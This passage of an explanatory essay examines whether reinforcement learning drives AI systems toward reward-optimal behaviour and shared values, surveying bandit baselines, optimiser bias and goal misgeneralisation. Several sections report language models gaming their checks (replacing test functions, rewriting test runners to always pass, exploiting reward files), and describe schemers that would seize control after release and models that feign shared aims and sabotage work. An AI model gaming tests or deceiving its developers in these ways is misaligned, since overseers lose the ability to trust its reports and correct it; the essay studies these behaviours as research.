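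Turner's stronger claim is that the limit is often not worth considering for general AI systems. Infinite training needs a definite source of data, and different mixtures of tasks can lead to different limits. The limit can also depend on whether the data or the training time goes to infinity first. A capable system might set its own learning rate to zero, which would break the condition on step sizes, and agents may avoid some experiences on purpose. This argument is persuasive for a system that learns while it acts in the world, but less so for one that trains in a fixed simulator, where the designers have specified the data and control the updates.

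### Rewards the learner has never sampled

The corridor calculation assumes that the robot can learn about the far exit only by reaching it. A defender can reply that capable models generalise to rewards they have never received. A robot that had practised in ten other corridors with a large reward at the far end might go right on its first visit to this one. In the comments on Turner's essay, jacob_cannell argued that an agent with a good model of the world would predict the higher reward and go for it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added that incomplete exploration would plausibly make a system pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. A system would encounter small, frequent mismatches, like the fluttering paper, without having to search for them.

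Language models also start reinforcement learning after reading a great deal about tests, graders and cheating. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood, when he wrote the essay, that this could give a model thoughts about reward early in training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The documents contained no demonstrations of hacking, but training on them could still increase or decrease how often the models hacked. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that earlier leading models mostly stumbled on hacks, whereas recent ones often reason about how they are being evaluated and then choose a hack.

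*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, found that this kind of generalisation can be weak. The researchers built about 750 programming problems, with 26 kinds of flaw among their checking programs and hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. They then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Across many variations of the set-up, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts at a solution that had passed weak tests.

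EleutherAI then trained larger models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. The two models were about equally able to find the new exploits, but after training on the same examples they had very different tendencies to use them.

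*Steering RL Training* (2025) reports a much faster result with an even smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-4B. The model could pass a programming problem by replacing the function that tested its answer. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09 per cent of the time. In every run without countermeasures, the model discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models hacked in 79 per cent of test cases.

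The starting rate helps to explain the speed. The model wrote 256 answers per step, so at 0.09 per cent it would have produced about 18 hacks or attempted hacks in the first 80 steps even if training had changed nothing. That is enough for training to reinforce. The corridor robot, by contrast, would need 10¹⁴ episodes for a single success. In a later post on early signs of hacking, EleutherAI similarly concludes that if a model's rate of hacking is so low that the expected number of hacks across all the answers it will write is many orders of magnitude below one, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks. However, developers may be unable to measure such low rates, or may overlook a more common hack.

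That post also suggests that chance plays a larger part early on than the defender's reply implies. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and examined its reasoning on new kinds of exploit. At an early checkpoint, 62.5 per cent of 56 successful exploits seemed accidental, because the reasoning before them didn't mention anything such as cheating or bypassing. Later, this was true of 16.7 per cent of 192. If the same holds in reinforcement learning, which this experiment did not use, a model may have to find some hacks by accident before it starts to look for them.

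Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used reinforcement learning on two much larger models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, and never told them about the hacks. Both models found some hacks fairly easily, with the help of a curriculum that encouraged exploration. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. In unfamiliar environments, the trained models hacked more than the untrained ones, but often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In one maze task, the model could have found the file that calculated its reward, but it usually didn't look. The few times it did, it exploited the file. Kimi never found the hacks in one of the training environments, a set of software repair tasks where GPT-OSS learned to skip all the tests. Yudelson and Ivanov had more trouble finding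 good training settings for Kimi, and say that longer or better-tuned runs might make the models seek reward more consistently.

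## Learning rules that end at different policies under the same reward

The corridor robot that prefers left would find the far exit in an endless run, after about 10¹⁴ episodes. Some learners can miss the best policy even in an endless run, on a task with one situation, two actions and no randomness in the rewards. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the baseline determines whether this can happen. This is a problem for premise 1 because the baseline is part of credit assignment and doesn't change the average update.

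### A bandit with two arms

The task is a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. A single number θ sets the policy, and the learner pulls the better arm with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the learner pulls each arm half the time, and it pulls the better arm more often as θ rises.

The basic policy gradient rule multiplies the reward minus the baseline b by the gradient of the log-probability. That gradient is 1 − p after a pull of the better arm and −p after a pull of the worse one, so the two possible changes to θ are (1 − b)(1 − p) and bp, before scaling by the step size α. Natural policy gradient, the variant that avoids the exponential delays when gradients are exact, also divides by p(1 − p). A confident policy hardly responds to a small change in θ, and the division makes up for this. The changes become:

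- after the better arm, θ changes by α(1 − b)/p
- after the worse arm, θ changes by αb/(1 − p)

The first happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so θ rises by α(1 − b) + αb = α per pull on average, whatever the baseline b is.

When the baseline b is −1, both rewards are above it, so each pull makes the learner more likely to choose the same arm again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. Pulling the better arm raises θ by 2α/p, and pulling the worse arm lowers it by α/(1 − p).

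A baseline of −1 has the same effect as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. The robot at the fork was in the same situation when it had no baseline, since taking either turn made it more likely to take that turn again.

### Pulling the worse arm for ever

Suppose θ starts at −1 and α is 1. The table follows a learner that keeps pulling the worse arm.

| Pull | θ before the pull | Chance of the worse arm | Chance of only worse pulls so far |
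|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | −2.37 | 0.914 | 0.668 |
| 3 | −3.46 | 0.970 | 0.648 |
| 4 | −4.49 | 0.989 | 0.641 |
| 5 | −5.50 | 0.996 | 0.638 |

The last column levels off at about 0.64, so the learner has about a 64 per cent chance of never pulling the better arm, however long it trains. In nearly all other runs, the first pull of the better arm raises θ so much that the learner stays with that arm from then on. Two learners with the same reward, rule and starting point can therefore end at opposite policies because of luck in the first few pulls. If θ starts at 0, so that both arms are equally likely on the first pull, the chance of pulling only the worse arm is still about 41 per cent.

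θ can fall for ever even though its average change is +1, because the average includes rare, large increases that a run gets only if it pulls the better arm. By the fifth pull, the better arm would raise θ by almost 500, but the learner has only a 0.4 per cent chance of pulling it.

Chung and colleagues proved that the chance of getting stuck is above zero for every fixed negative baseline and every positive step size. When θ starts at θ₀ ≤ 0, they give a lower bound:

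P(worse arm for ever) ≥ (1 − e^(θ₀)) · (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

For the example, this is (1 − e⁻¹)(1 − e⁻²) ≈ 0.55. The true figure is higher because the proof overestimates the chance of choosing the better arm and treats each fall in θ as exactly 1, though each is slightly larger.

They also simulated 100 runs of 200 pulls at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. The learner settled on the worse arm in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. Larger steps also made it settle sooner.

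Any fixed baseline b between 0 and 1 removes the problem. With b = 0.5 and θ = −1, pulling the better arm raises θ by 1.86. Pulling the worse arm raises it by 0.68, because a reward of 0 is now below the baseline. Every pull raises θ by at least α times the smaller of b and 1 − b, so the learner always converges to the better arm.

Variance doesn't explain these results, although the textbook reason for using a baseline is to make updates less variable. In the two-armed bandit, the variance is lowest at b = 1 − p, and baselines equally far above and below that value give updates the same variance. Yet the learner can get stuck on the worse arm if the baseline is more than 1 below that value. With a baseline more than 1 above it, the learner is certain to come, at some point, as close as you like to always pulling the better arm, although it may not stay there.

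Chung and colleagues proved that, with three arms, the baseline that minimises variance can itself cause the learner to end up pulling a suboptimal arm for ever. In their example, the arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. If the learner starts by pulling all three equally often, the minimum-variance baseline is about 0.57. This is below 0.7, so each pull of the second-best arm makes the learner more likely to pull it again. As that probability rises, the baseline falls towards 0.5, and further pulls continue to reinforce the arm. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has a higher variance but leads to the best arm with probability 1, because only the best arm's reward is above the baseline. To choose such a baseline, however, the designer has to know roughly what rewards the two best arms give.

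The proofs cover only bandits, but Chung and colleagues found similar effects in a grid of four rooms. The best goal was in the room furthest from the start, and two nearer rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3. With a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, natural policy gradient settled on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Learners with higher baselines earned more reward but had not fully converged to the best policy.

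### How fast a learner commits

Whether a learner can go forever without pulling the better arm depends on how fast its chance of pulling that arm shrinks. The same arithmetic applies to the step sizes in Q-learning. If the chance falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the learner has a probability of one half of never pulling the better arm. If it falls only as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the learner is certain to pull that arm eventually.

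In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) based a measure on this idea, the committal rate. Suppose a learner happens to choose the same action every time, and after t updates some probability is left for the other actions. The algorithm's committal rate on the repeated action is the largest κ (kappa) for which this leftover probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ. They proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every suboptimal action. The basic policy gradient rule has a rate of exactly 1. For natural policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, the leftover probability shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite. A low rate doesn't guarantee reaching the best policy, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0.

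Mei and colleagues also found a trade-off between speed and certainty. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient approaches the optimum exponentially fast, whereas the basic rule's shortfall in reward shrinks only as 1/t. When the learner has to estimate the gradient from its own actions, any algorithm in a broad class either reaches the optimum with certainty, but no faster than 1/t, or has some chance of converging faster and some chance of ending at the wrong policy. The result doesn't cover algorithms with outside information about which action is best.

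PPO and related methods derive from natural policy gradient, so Mei and colleagues think the conflict helps explain why the same algorithm can perform very differently with different random seeds. A practical remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. If one run fails 22 per cent of the time, three independent runs all fail only about 1 per cent of the time. But somebody then has to choose between the finished policies, and any single run can still end at the wrong one.

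Later results favor the convergence argument more. *Beyond variance reduction* leaves open whether the most common baseline, the current policy's expected reward, always leads to the best policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy with probability 1. Suppose the learner almost always pulls an arm with reward 0.7. Its expected reward is then close to 0.7, so another pull barely raises that arm's probability, and the committal rate falls from infinity to 1. A critic estimates this baseline, and much of the reinforcement learning on language models approximates it with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

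The proof assumes that the learner knows its expected reward exactly, and even guaranteed convergence can be slow. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had an average reward of 0.97, but the learner started out choosing an action with an average reward of 0.95 about 88 per cent of the time. It took about 8 million updates to move away from that action.

The basic policy gradient rule is even safer. Chung and colleagues proved that it converges to the better of two arms with any baseline if the step sizes shrink suitably, although in their experiments a negative baseline could leave it near the worse arm for a long time. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee for the basic rule on bandits to any constant step size, including sizes far too large for the standard proofs. The known failures therefore come from particular combinations of update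 rule and baseline, and many other combinations end at the same reward.

### Enforced exploration

A designer can also fix natural policy gradient without changing the baseline. The learner draws its actions from a separate policy that gives every action some minimum probability, and the update divides by the probability that this policy gave the chosen action. Chung and colleagues proved that the learned policy then converges to the best arm for any bounded baseline, as long as t·εₜ² grows without limit, where εₜ is the minimum probability at step t. A constant minimum of 5 per cent meets this condition, but one that shrinks as 1/√t does not, because t·εₜ² stays at 1.

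A minimum probability forces the learner to keep taking actions it has good evidence against. In the two-armed bandit, a 5 per cent minimum lowers the average reward by 0.05 per pull for as long as training lasts. Bad actions do little harm in a simulator, but they can make a robot fall down the stairs. The guarantee also has little practical value for a language model when each whole reply counts as one action, because there are far too many possible replies to give each a useful minimum probability. Another common method is to add a bonus for keeping the policy random. Chung and colleagues point out that this may stop the learner from getting stuck, but it also prevents the policy from fully reaching the optimum.

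The convergence argument still holds where exploration is practical and designers enforce it. A defender could add this requirement to premise 1 and say that natural policy gradient with a baseline of −1 was never competent. This is a fair reply, but it implies that competence can depend on the baseline. The average update is the same with every baseline, so a designer can't establish competence by checking that the algorithm improves the policy on average.

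### Ceilings in language-model training

Nobody has proofs of this kind for large language models, so the evidence comes from learning curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.) They measured the pass rate R, the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to its growth with computing power C:

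R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave A = 0.61, C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours and B = 1.92. On that curve, the model makes about 70 per cent of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours and 97 per cent by 16,000.

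Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training recipe changed A even when the model and data were the same. If the details of the algorithm affected only speed, they would change only B and C_mid. Numerical precision had the largest effect. The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update uses the ratio between them. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

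The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, mattered too. In one widely used version, DAPO, a token in a successful answer drops out of the update once its probability has risen by more than a set limit since the model wrote it. An alternative, CISPO, keeps the token in the update but caps its weight. In the early comparisons, CISPO and a third version, GSPO, both had a much higher ceiling than DAPO. Increasing DAPO's limit first raised its ceiling and then lowered it. These formulas determine which tokens get credit for a correct answer, so credit assignment appeared to affect where training levels off.

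Other choices mostly changed how fast the model improved. Performance was about the same whether rewards were scaled by their spread within one prompt, by their spread across the whole batch, or not at all. Khatri and colleagues say the curriculum, meaning which problems the model trains on and when, also mainly affects speed. But in one of their comparisons, permanently dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time raised the performance ceiling.

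A second set of experiments favours the convergence argument. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within about 0.02 of each other, which is the margin of error they estimated from three repeats of the same recipe. Even going back to DAPO or to lower precision made little difference to the ceiling, though DAPO was slower, with a B of 1.77 compared with 2.01.

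A defender can conclude that good algorithms share a ceiling and that faults such as rounding errors caused the low ceilings. That is plausible for precision, but these versions shared most of their parts, and several recipes published by other developers levelled off lower than ScaleRL. The precision fix also still helped when Khatri and colleagues tested ScaleRL on a larger model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.61 is not the optimum, since larger batches or longer answers each raised the fitted ceiling to 0.645. Part of the remaining gap may reflect failure to generalise to the held-back problems, which better optimisation of the training reward would not necessarily fix.

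All these ceilings are extrapolations. The early comparisons began with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and only the more stable versions continued to around 5,000 to 7,000. The original baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500, so it might never reach its fitted ceiling. The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve fitted. For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, A − D/C^B, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards and 0.74 when fitted from 5,000. The run then followed the sigmoid up to 100,000 GPU-hours, which is good evidence for the sigmoid over that range but doesn't show what would happen in a much longer run.

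*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) found the sigmoid's ceiling "weakly identified" at its compute budget, and replaced the sigmoid with a formula in which reward grows linearly with the logarithm of compute, without a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two curves were often almost indistinguishable over that range. By step 350, the run on mathematics alone was closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the run on mathematics and code had levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Two recipes with different fitted ceilings may therefore differ permanently, or one may just be much slower.

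### Equally good strategies

Premise 3 can fail even when every learner earns the maximum reward. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified language model that first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. Suppose that before training, it uses systematic search on a certain problem 30 per cent of the time, algebra 10 per cent, and a method that fails 60 per cent. If search and algebra always give the right answer, any mixture of the two is optimal.

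The final mixture depends on whether the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as many recipes do. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the trained model approaches 75 per cent search and 25 per cent algebra, the original three-to-one ratio. With no penalty, it approaches 100 per cent search, because updates favour the strategy that was more common at the start. Both end points earn full reward. A model that started with more algebra than search would end at a different policy in either case, so the initial weights matter as well as the training method.

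The derivation assumes exact gradients and training problems that don't interfere with one another, but real models show a similar narrowing. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after training it on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used only one. But about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, although the original model might have produced it in a larger sample.

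Cheng and colleagues also trained a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. After only 200 training steps, neither model was near the limit of training. More training might bring them closer together, but only where one model's strategy earned less reward than the other's. In the simplified model without a penalty, search and algebra earn the same reward, so further training on that reward would not bring the algebra back.

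## Why reward-optimal behaviour leaves values open

Suppose two office robots have finished learning, and neither could earn more reward in the training office. The convergence argument still needs premise 3, that all learners at the optimum have the same policy, and premise 4, that the same policy brings the same values. Premise 3 may fail because different policies can earn the same maximum reward, as when a language model can solve a problem by either search or algebra. It may also fail because the robots' policies match everywhere they were trained but differ in a kitchen that neither robot entered. Premise 4 may fail because the robots can have different motives for the same actions. One may carry cans to the bin because it wants a clean floor, and the other because it wants a high count from the camera.

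### How a learning rule breaks a tie

The smallest example is a learner with two weights. Suppose a robot predicts the reward for an outcome from two measurements: how many litres of rubbish have left the floor, and how many items the camera has registered. It multiplies the litres by w₁ and the items by w₂, and adds the results. In training, every outcome is the same. Two litres leave the floor, the camera registers one item, and the reward is 2. The prediction is therefore perfect whenever

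2w₁ + w₂ = 2

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and the learning rule, or optimiser, determines which pair the robot ends up with. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because w₁ has twice the effect of w₂, it moves twice as far. Starting from (0, 0), the weights reach (0.8, 0.4) and stop. Steepest coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest effect, so it raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. Adam, which is widely used to train large language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This cancels the factor of two, so both weights rise together to about 0.67.

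Suppose someone waves a can in front of the camera. The camera registers one item, but no rubbish leaves the floor, so the prediction is w₂.

| Learning rule | Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction for the waved can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Steepest coordinate descent | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |

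All four learners predict the training reward with zero error, so further training on the same outcome changes nothing. In Byrnes's design, where the learned value function comes close to being the system's values, these robots would have different desires. The one that started at (0, 2) would care only about the camera, and the one that used coordinate descent wouldn't care about it.

A defender of the convergence argument can answer this example by adding experience. If training also includes waved cans, and each earns a reward of 2, then w₂ must be 2 and w₁ must be 0. With suitable step sizes, all four learners converge to these weights. But when a linear learner has more weights than training examples, there are always different sets of weights that fit those examples equally well.

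Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved general versions of these results for linear models. Every gradient descent update is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in those directions, which here means along (2, 1). If gradient descent converges to a perfect fit, that fit is the one nearest to the starting point, whatever the step size. Researchers call this kind of inductive bias the implicit bias of an optimiser. Some other update rules, such as natural gradient descent, can reach different perfect fits from the same starting point depending on the step size.

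### What longer training erases

Some of these differences disappear with more training if the task is classification. Suppose the robot only has to recognise the training outcome as a success, and training minimises e^(−score), where the score is 2w₁ + w₂. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and only their ratio converges. With gradient descent, the ratio of w₁ to w₂ approaches 2:1 from every starting point, including (0, 2). With coordinate descent, w₂ becomes negligible relative to w₁.

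Gunasekar and colleagues proved in general that the weights of a linear classifier approach the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the lowest score on any training example when the weights have a given size. The measure of size depends on the optimiser. It is the length of the weight vector for gradient descent and the sum of the absolute weights for coordinate descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the theory to Adam and a newer optimiser, Muon, in a class of non-linear networks. For Adam, size is the largest absolute weight, so the ratio in the example would approach 1:1. Gronich and Vardi assume that the network fits its training data, that its weights settle into a fixed direction and that the step size shrinks. Under these assumptions, they prove only that the direction meets the first-order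 conditions for the largest margin.

In these cases, the limit removes the effect of the starting point but keeps the effect of the learning rule, which the convergence argument implies should make no difference. Even the effect of the starting point fades extremely slowly. With gradient descent from (0, 2) and a step size of 1, the ratio is only about 1.15:1 after a million updates, and reaching 1.9:1 would take about 5 × 10⁸² updates.

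Whether such biases matter in practice is an empirical question. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have judged optimisers too much by their speed, and that changing the optimiser also changes "which weights get blamed for what part of the loss". They trained networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights interact, kept more of their performance on the earlier versions than networks trained with plain gradient descent or a variant of Adam. Their internal representations also used fewer dimensions, even when all the networks began with identical weights. Pascanu and colleagues offer these experiments as illustrations, and the networks were tiny. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes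 a similar effect in noisy financial data, where different optimisers produced different functions with statistically indistinguishable test losses.

### Ties in reinforcement learning

A reward signal usually leaves more behaviours tied for best than a set of correct answers does, because any behaviour that scores well will satisfy it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studies this with a small network that sees a handwritten digit and earns a reward for naming any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. Reinforcement learning settled on a policy close to the one the network started with. Supervised training, which teaches a network to copy given answers, could move it much further, depending on which correct answers it had to copy.

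The same team trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. When models had equal scores on the new task, unrelated tests showed that those trained by reinforcement learning had lost almost none of their earlier abilities, while supervised models had lost a good deal. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training objective contained no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The distance between a model's answers on the new task and the original model's answers explained 96 per cent of the variation in these losses in the digit task and 71 per cent in the language models.

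Shenfeld and colleagues also argue, from a simplified model of training, that policy gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. The language model that began with three times as much search as algebra would then keep that ratio, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' derivation it ends up using only search when there is no penalty. The two analyses simplify training in different ways, but in both, the final mix of equally rewarded answers depends on the starting model. A language model may therefore keep the preferences it acquired from human text wherever the reward doesn't favour changing them.

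### Situations the final policy never visits

An optimal policy's behaviour in unfamiliar situations can also depend on mistakes it made earlier in training and no longer makes. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied controllers that push a system towards a target. The cost at each step is the squared distance from the target, and the best controller removes the whole deviation in one step. Training uses only a few starting states, so infinitely many controllers have the lowest possible training cost, and they can differ arbitrarily in how they respond to deviations in directions those states don't cover.

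What policy gradient learns about those other directions depends on where the system goes while the controller still performs poorly. In some systems, the early mistakes never take it outside the directions of the starting states, and the trained controller then does nothing to correct any other deviation, however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues also constructed a system in which an uncorrected deviation rotates through every direction, so an untrained controller encounters all of them on its first run. With five directions and runs of 20 steps, the trained controller's squared error from starting states not used in training is at most about 10 per cent of that of a controller that ignores those states, and with runs of 95 steps it is below 1 per cent.

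Once trained, this controller goes straight from its training start to the target and never visits the other directions again. Another algorithm that reached equally optimal training performance without visiting those directions early in training could behave quite differently in them. The course of training therefore determines which optimum the learner reaches. The proofs cover linear systems, but Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with non-linear systems and neural networks.

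### Rare situations and approximate optimality

Real training also includes situations that are rare but not absent. Suppose a proxy calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal except in a fraction α of training situations, and that pursuing the proxy there loses at most Δ in return. Then

average loss from pursuing the proxy ≤ αΔ

If an open sack replaces the bin in one training run in a thousand, a robot that insists on finding the bin loses at most 0.81 in that run, or 0.00081 on average across all runs. A training process that stops within 0.001 of the best possible return can't rule this robot out. Developers would also find it hard to detect this loss by averaging returns. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, they would need about 60,000 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.00081.

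A policy that is exactly optimal for the training mixture has to use the sack, so this gap closes in the limit as long as α is above zero and the learner keeps improving. If α is zero, no amount of training closes it. In the best-known example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored it. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin elsewhere in 2 per cent of training levels prevented the failure.

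Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved this formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than the margin ε within which training approaches the optimum, then some policy that fully pursues the proxy counts as near-optimal. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on the learner's implicit bias.

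They also trained agents with PPO in small grid worlds, and the agents did fail in this way. In one task, a mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of the training levels. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and placing it away from the dish in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent the failure. Training for substantially longer in the dish task made the agents only slightly more robust.

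Abdel Sadek and colleagues had success with a second program, an adversary, that selected levels where the agent's return fell furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary shows it more levels with the cheese away from the corner. If training brings the worst shortfall on any mixture of levels to within ε of its minimum, the policy is within ε of optimal on every mixture, which rules out serious misgeneralisation. In the corner task, every version of the method learned the right goal when 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished that goal from the proxy. The strongest version succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of such levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. But it required the best possible return for each level. With estimates instead, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests.

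These results are some evidence for the convergence argument, because agents with the same kind of network and update rule learned the intended goal once training covered the right situations. But the results depend on the reward being correct in the rare situations, and they count against the idea that the reward function alone determines values. Two developers could give the mouse the same reward for reaching cheese and end up with mice that have different goals because they chose different mazes.

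### Motives that earn the same reward

A system that understands how training works may earn full reward for reasons that have little to do with the task. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this possibility in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). In their model, a pattern of computation inside an AI system gains influence if it produces actions that cause training to strengthen that pattern. A system has a motivation for X if it favours actions it believes will lead to X. This definition describes how the system chooses, without making a claim about its internal mechanism.

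Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. A reward-seeker tries to raise that total directly. A schemer, the subject of Carlsmith's report, earns reward now to gain power later for some long-term goal. A third system might combine narrower motives, such as a desire to pass tests, including faulty ones, and a desire to write whatever the scoring model likes. If all three are competent and the third has its motives in the right proportions, they all earn the maximum reward. But the schemer would try to take control from its developers if it got a safe opportunity after release. The other two would do so only if that happened to increase reward or satisfy one of the narrower motives.

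The motivation developers intended may earn less reward than any of these. If one test is faulty, a model motivated to write correct code loses a point that the others get. Developers can fix this by correcting the test or by changing the instructions to ask for code that passes it.

When several motivations earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything besides reward that makes one motivation more likely than another. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which favours schemers. A preference for fast computation counts against them, as in Carlsmith's example. Some priors, including the habits a model picked up from human text, fade as training continues, but others persist. If a schemer never has reason to do anything in training except earn reward, the circuitry for its original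 goal may degrade, leaving a reward-seeker. More training would then make reward-seeking more likely, even though the reward never favoured it.

Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to expect fewer mixtures. Suppose the coding agent meets a new kind of task for which it has no special habit, but knows which actions would earn reward. A general motive such as reward-seeking leads it to those actions at once, so training strengthens that motive. Similarly, language models learn general patterns that help to predict many texts, as well as memorising particular ones. With enough variety in training, this pressure could remove most narrow motives, which supports the weaker claim that training moves systems closer to reward. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each kind would be enough. The argument also gives little reason to expect reward-seekers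 rather than schemers, since both have general motives. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach maximum reward, and they accept that their model will predict poorly if early updates strongly affect later ones.

Even "seeking reward" covers several motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes a model that wants high reward for the whole episode from one that wants high return for its current action alone. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and is not discounted, the two quantities are equal at every step, so the two models behave identically. A third model might want influence after its release. To tell it apart, developers could run what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they offer the model control over its own reward in a sealed environment and tell it truthfully what they are doing. The test works only if the model believes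 them. If it does, a model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, while one that wants influence after its release should decline.

The way a training algorithm assigns credit could affect which of these motivations training favours, even if the reward stays the same. PPO limits how strongly an update can respond to a single action. According to Redwood Research, such limits can give the actions within an episode slightly different incentives, which favours caring about the return for each action over caring about the whole episode. The effect is speculative, and Redwood Research considers such a motivation less plausible when each action is a single token.

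### Rewarding the same hack under different instructions

Researchers can test this by varying the instructions while rewarding the same action. Suppose a model earns reward by tampering with the tests for its program. Tampering is disobedient if the prompt forbids it, but consistent with following instructions if the prompt permits it. Developers who use inoculation prompting permit it during training, hoping that the model won't learn to disobey as well as to tamper.

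MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in November 2025 with coding environments from the company's production training. They first trained a model on synthetic documents that described possible hacks, then used reinforcement learning to reward hacking. The model went on to misbehave in other settings, pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging work. With an inoculation prompt, the model learned to hack at a similar rate, but this wider misbehaviour was much weaker. Yudelson and Ivanov note that preventing the hacks and adding varied safety training also worked.

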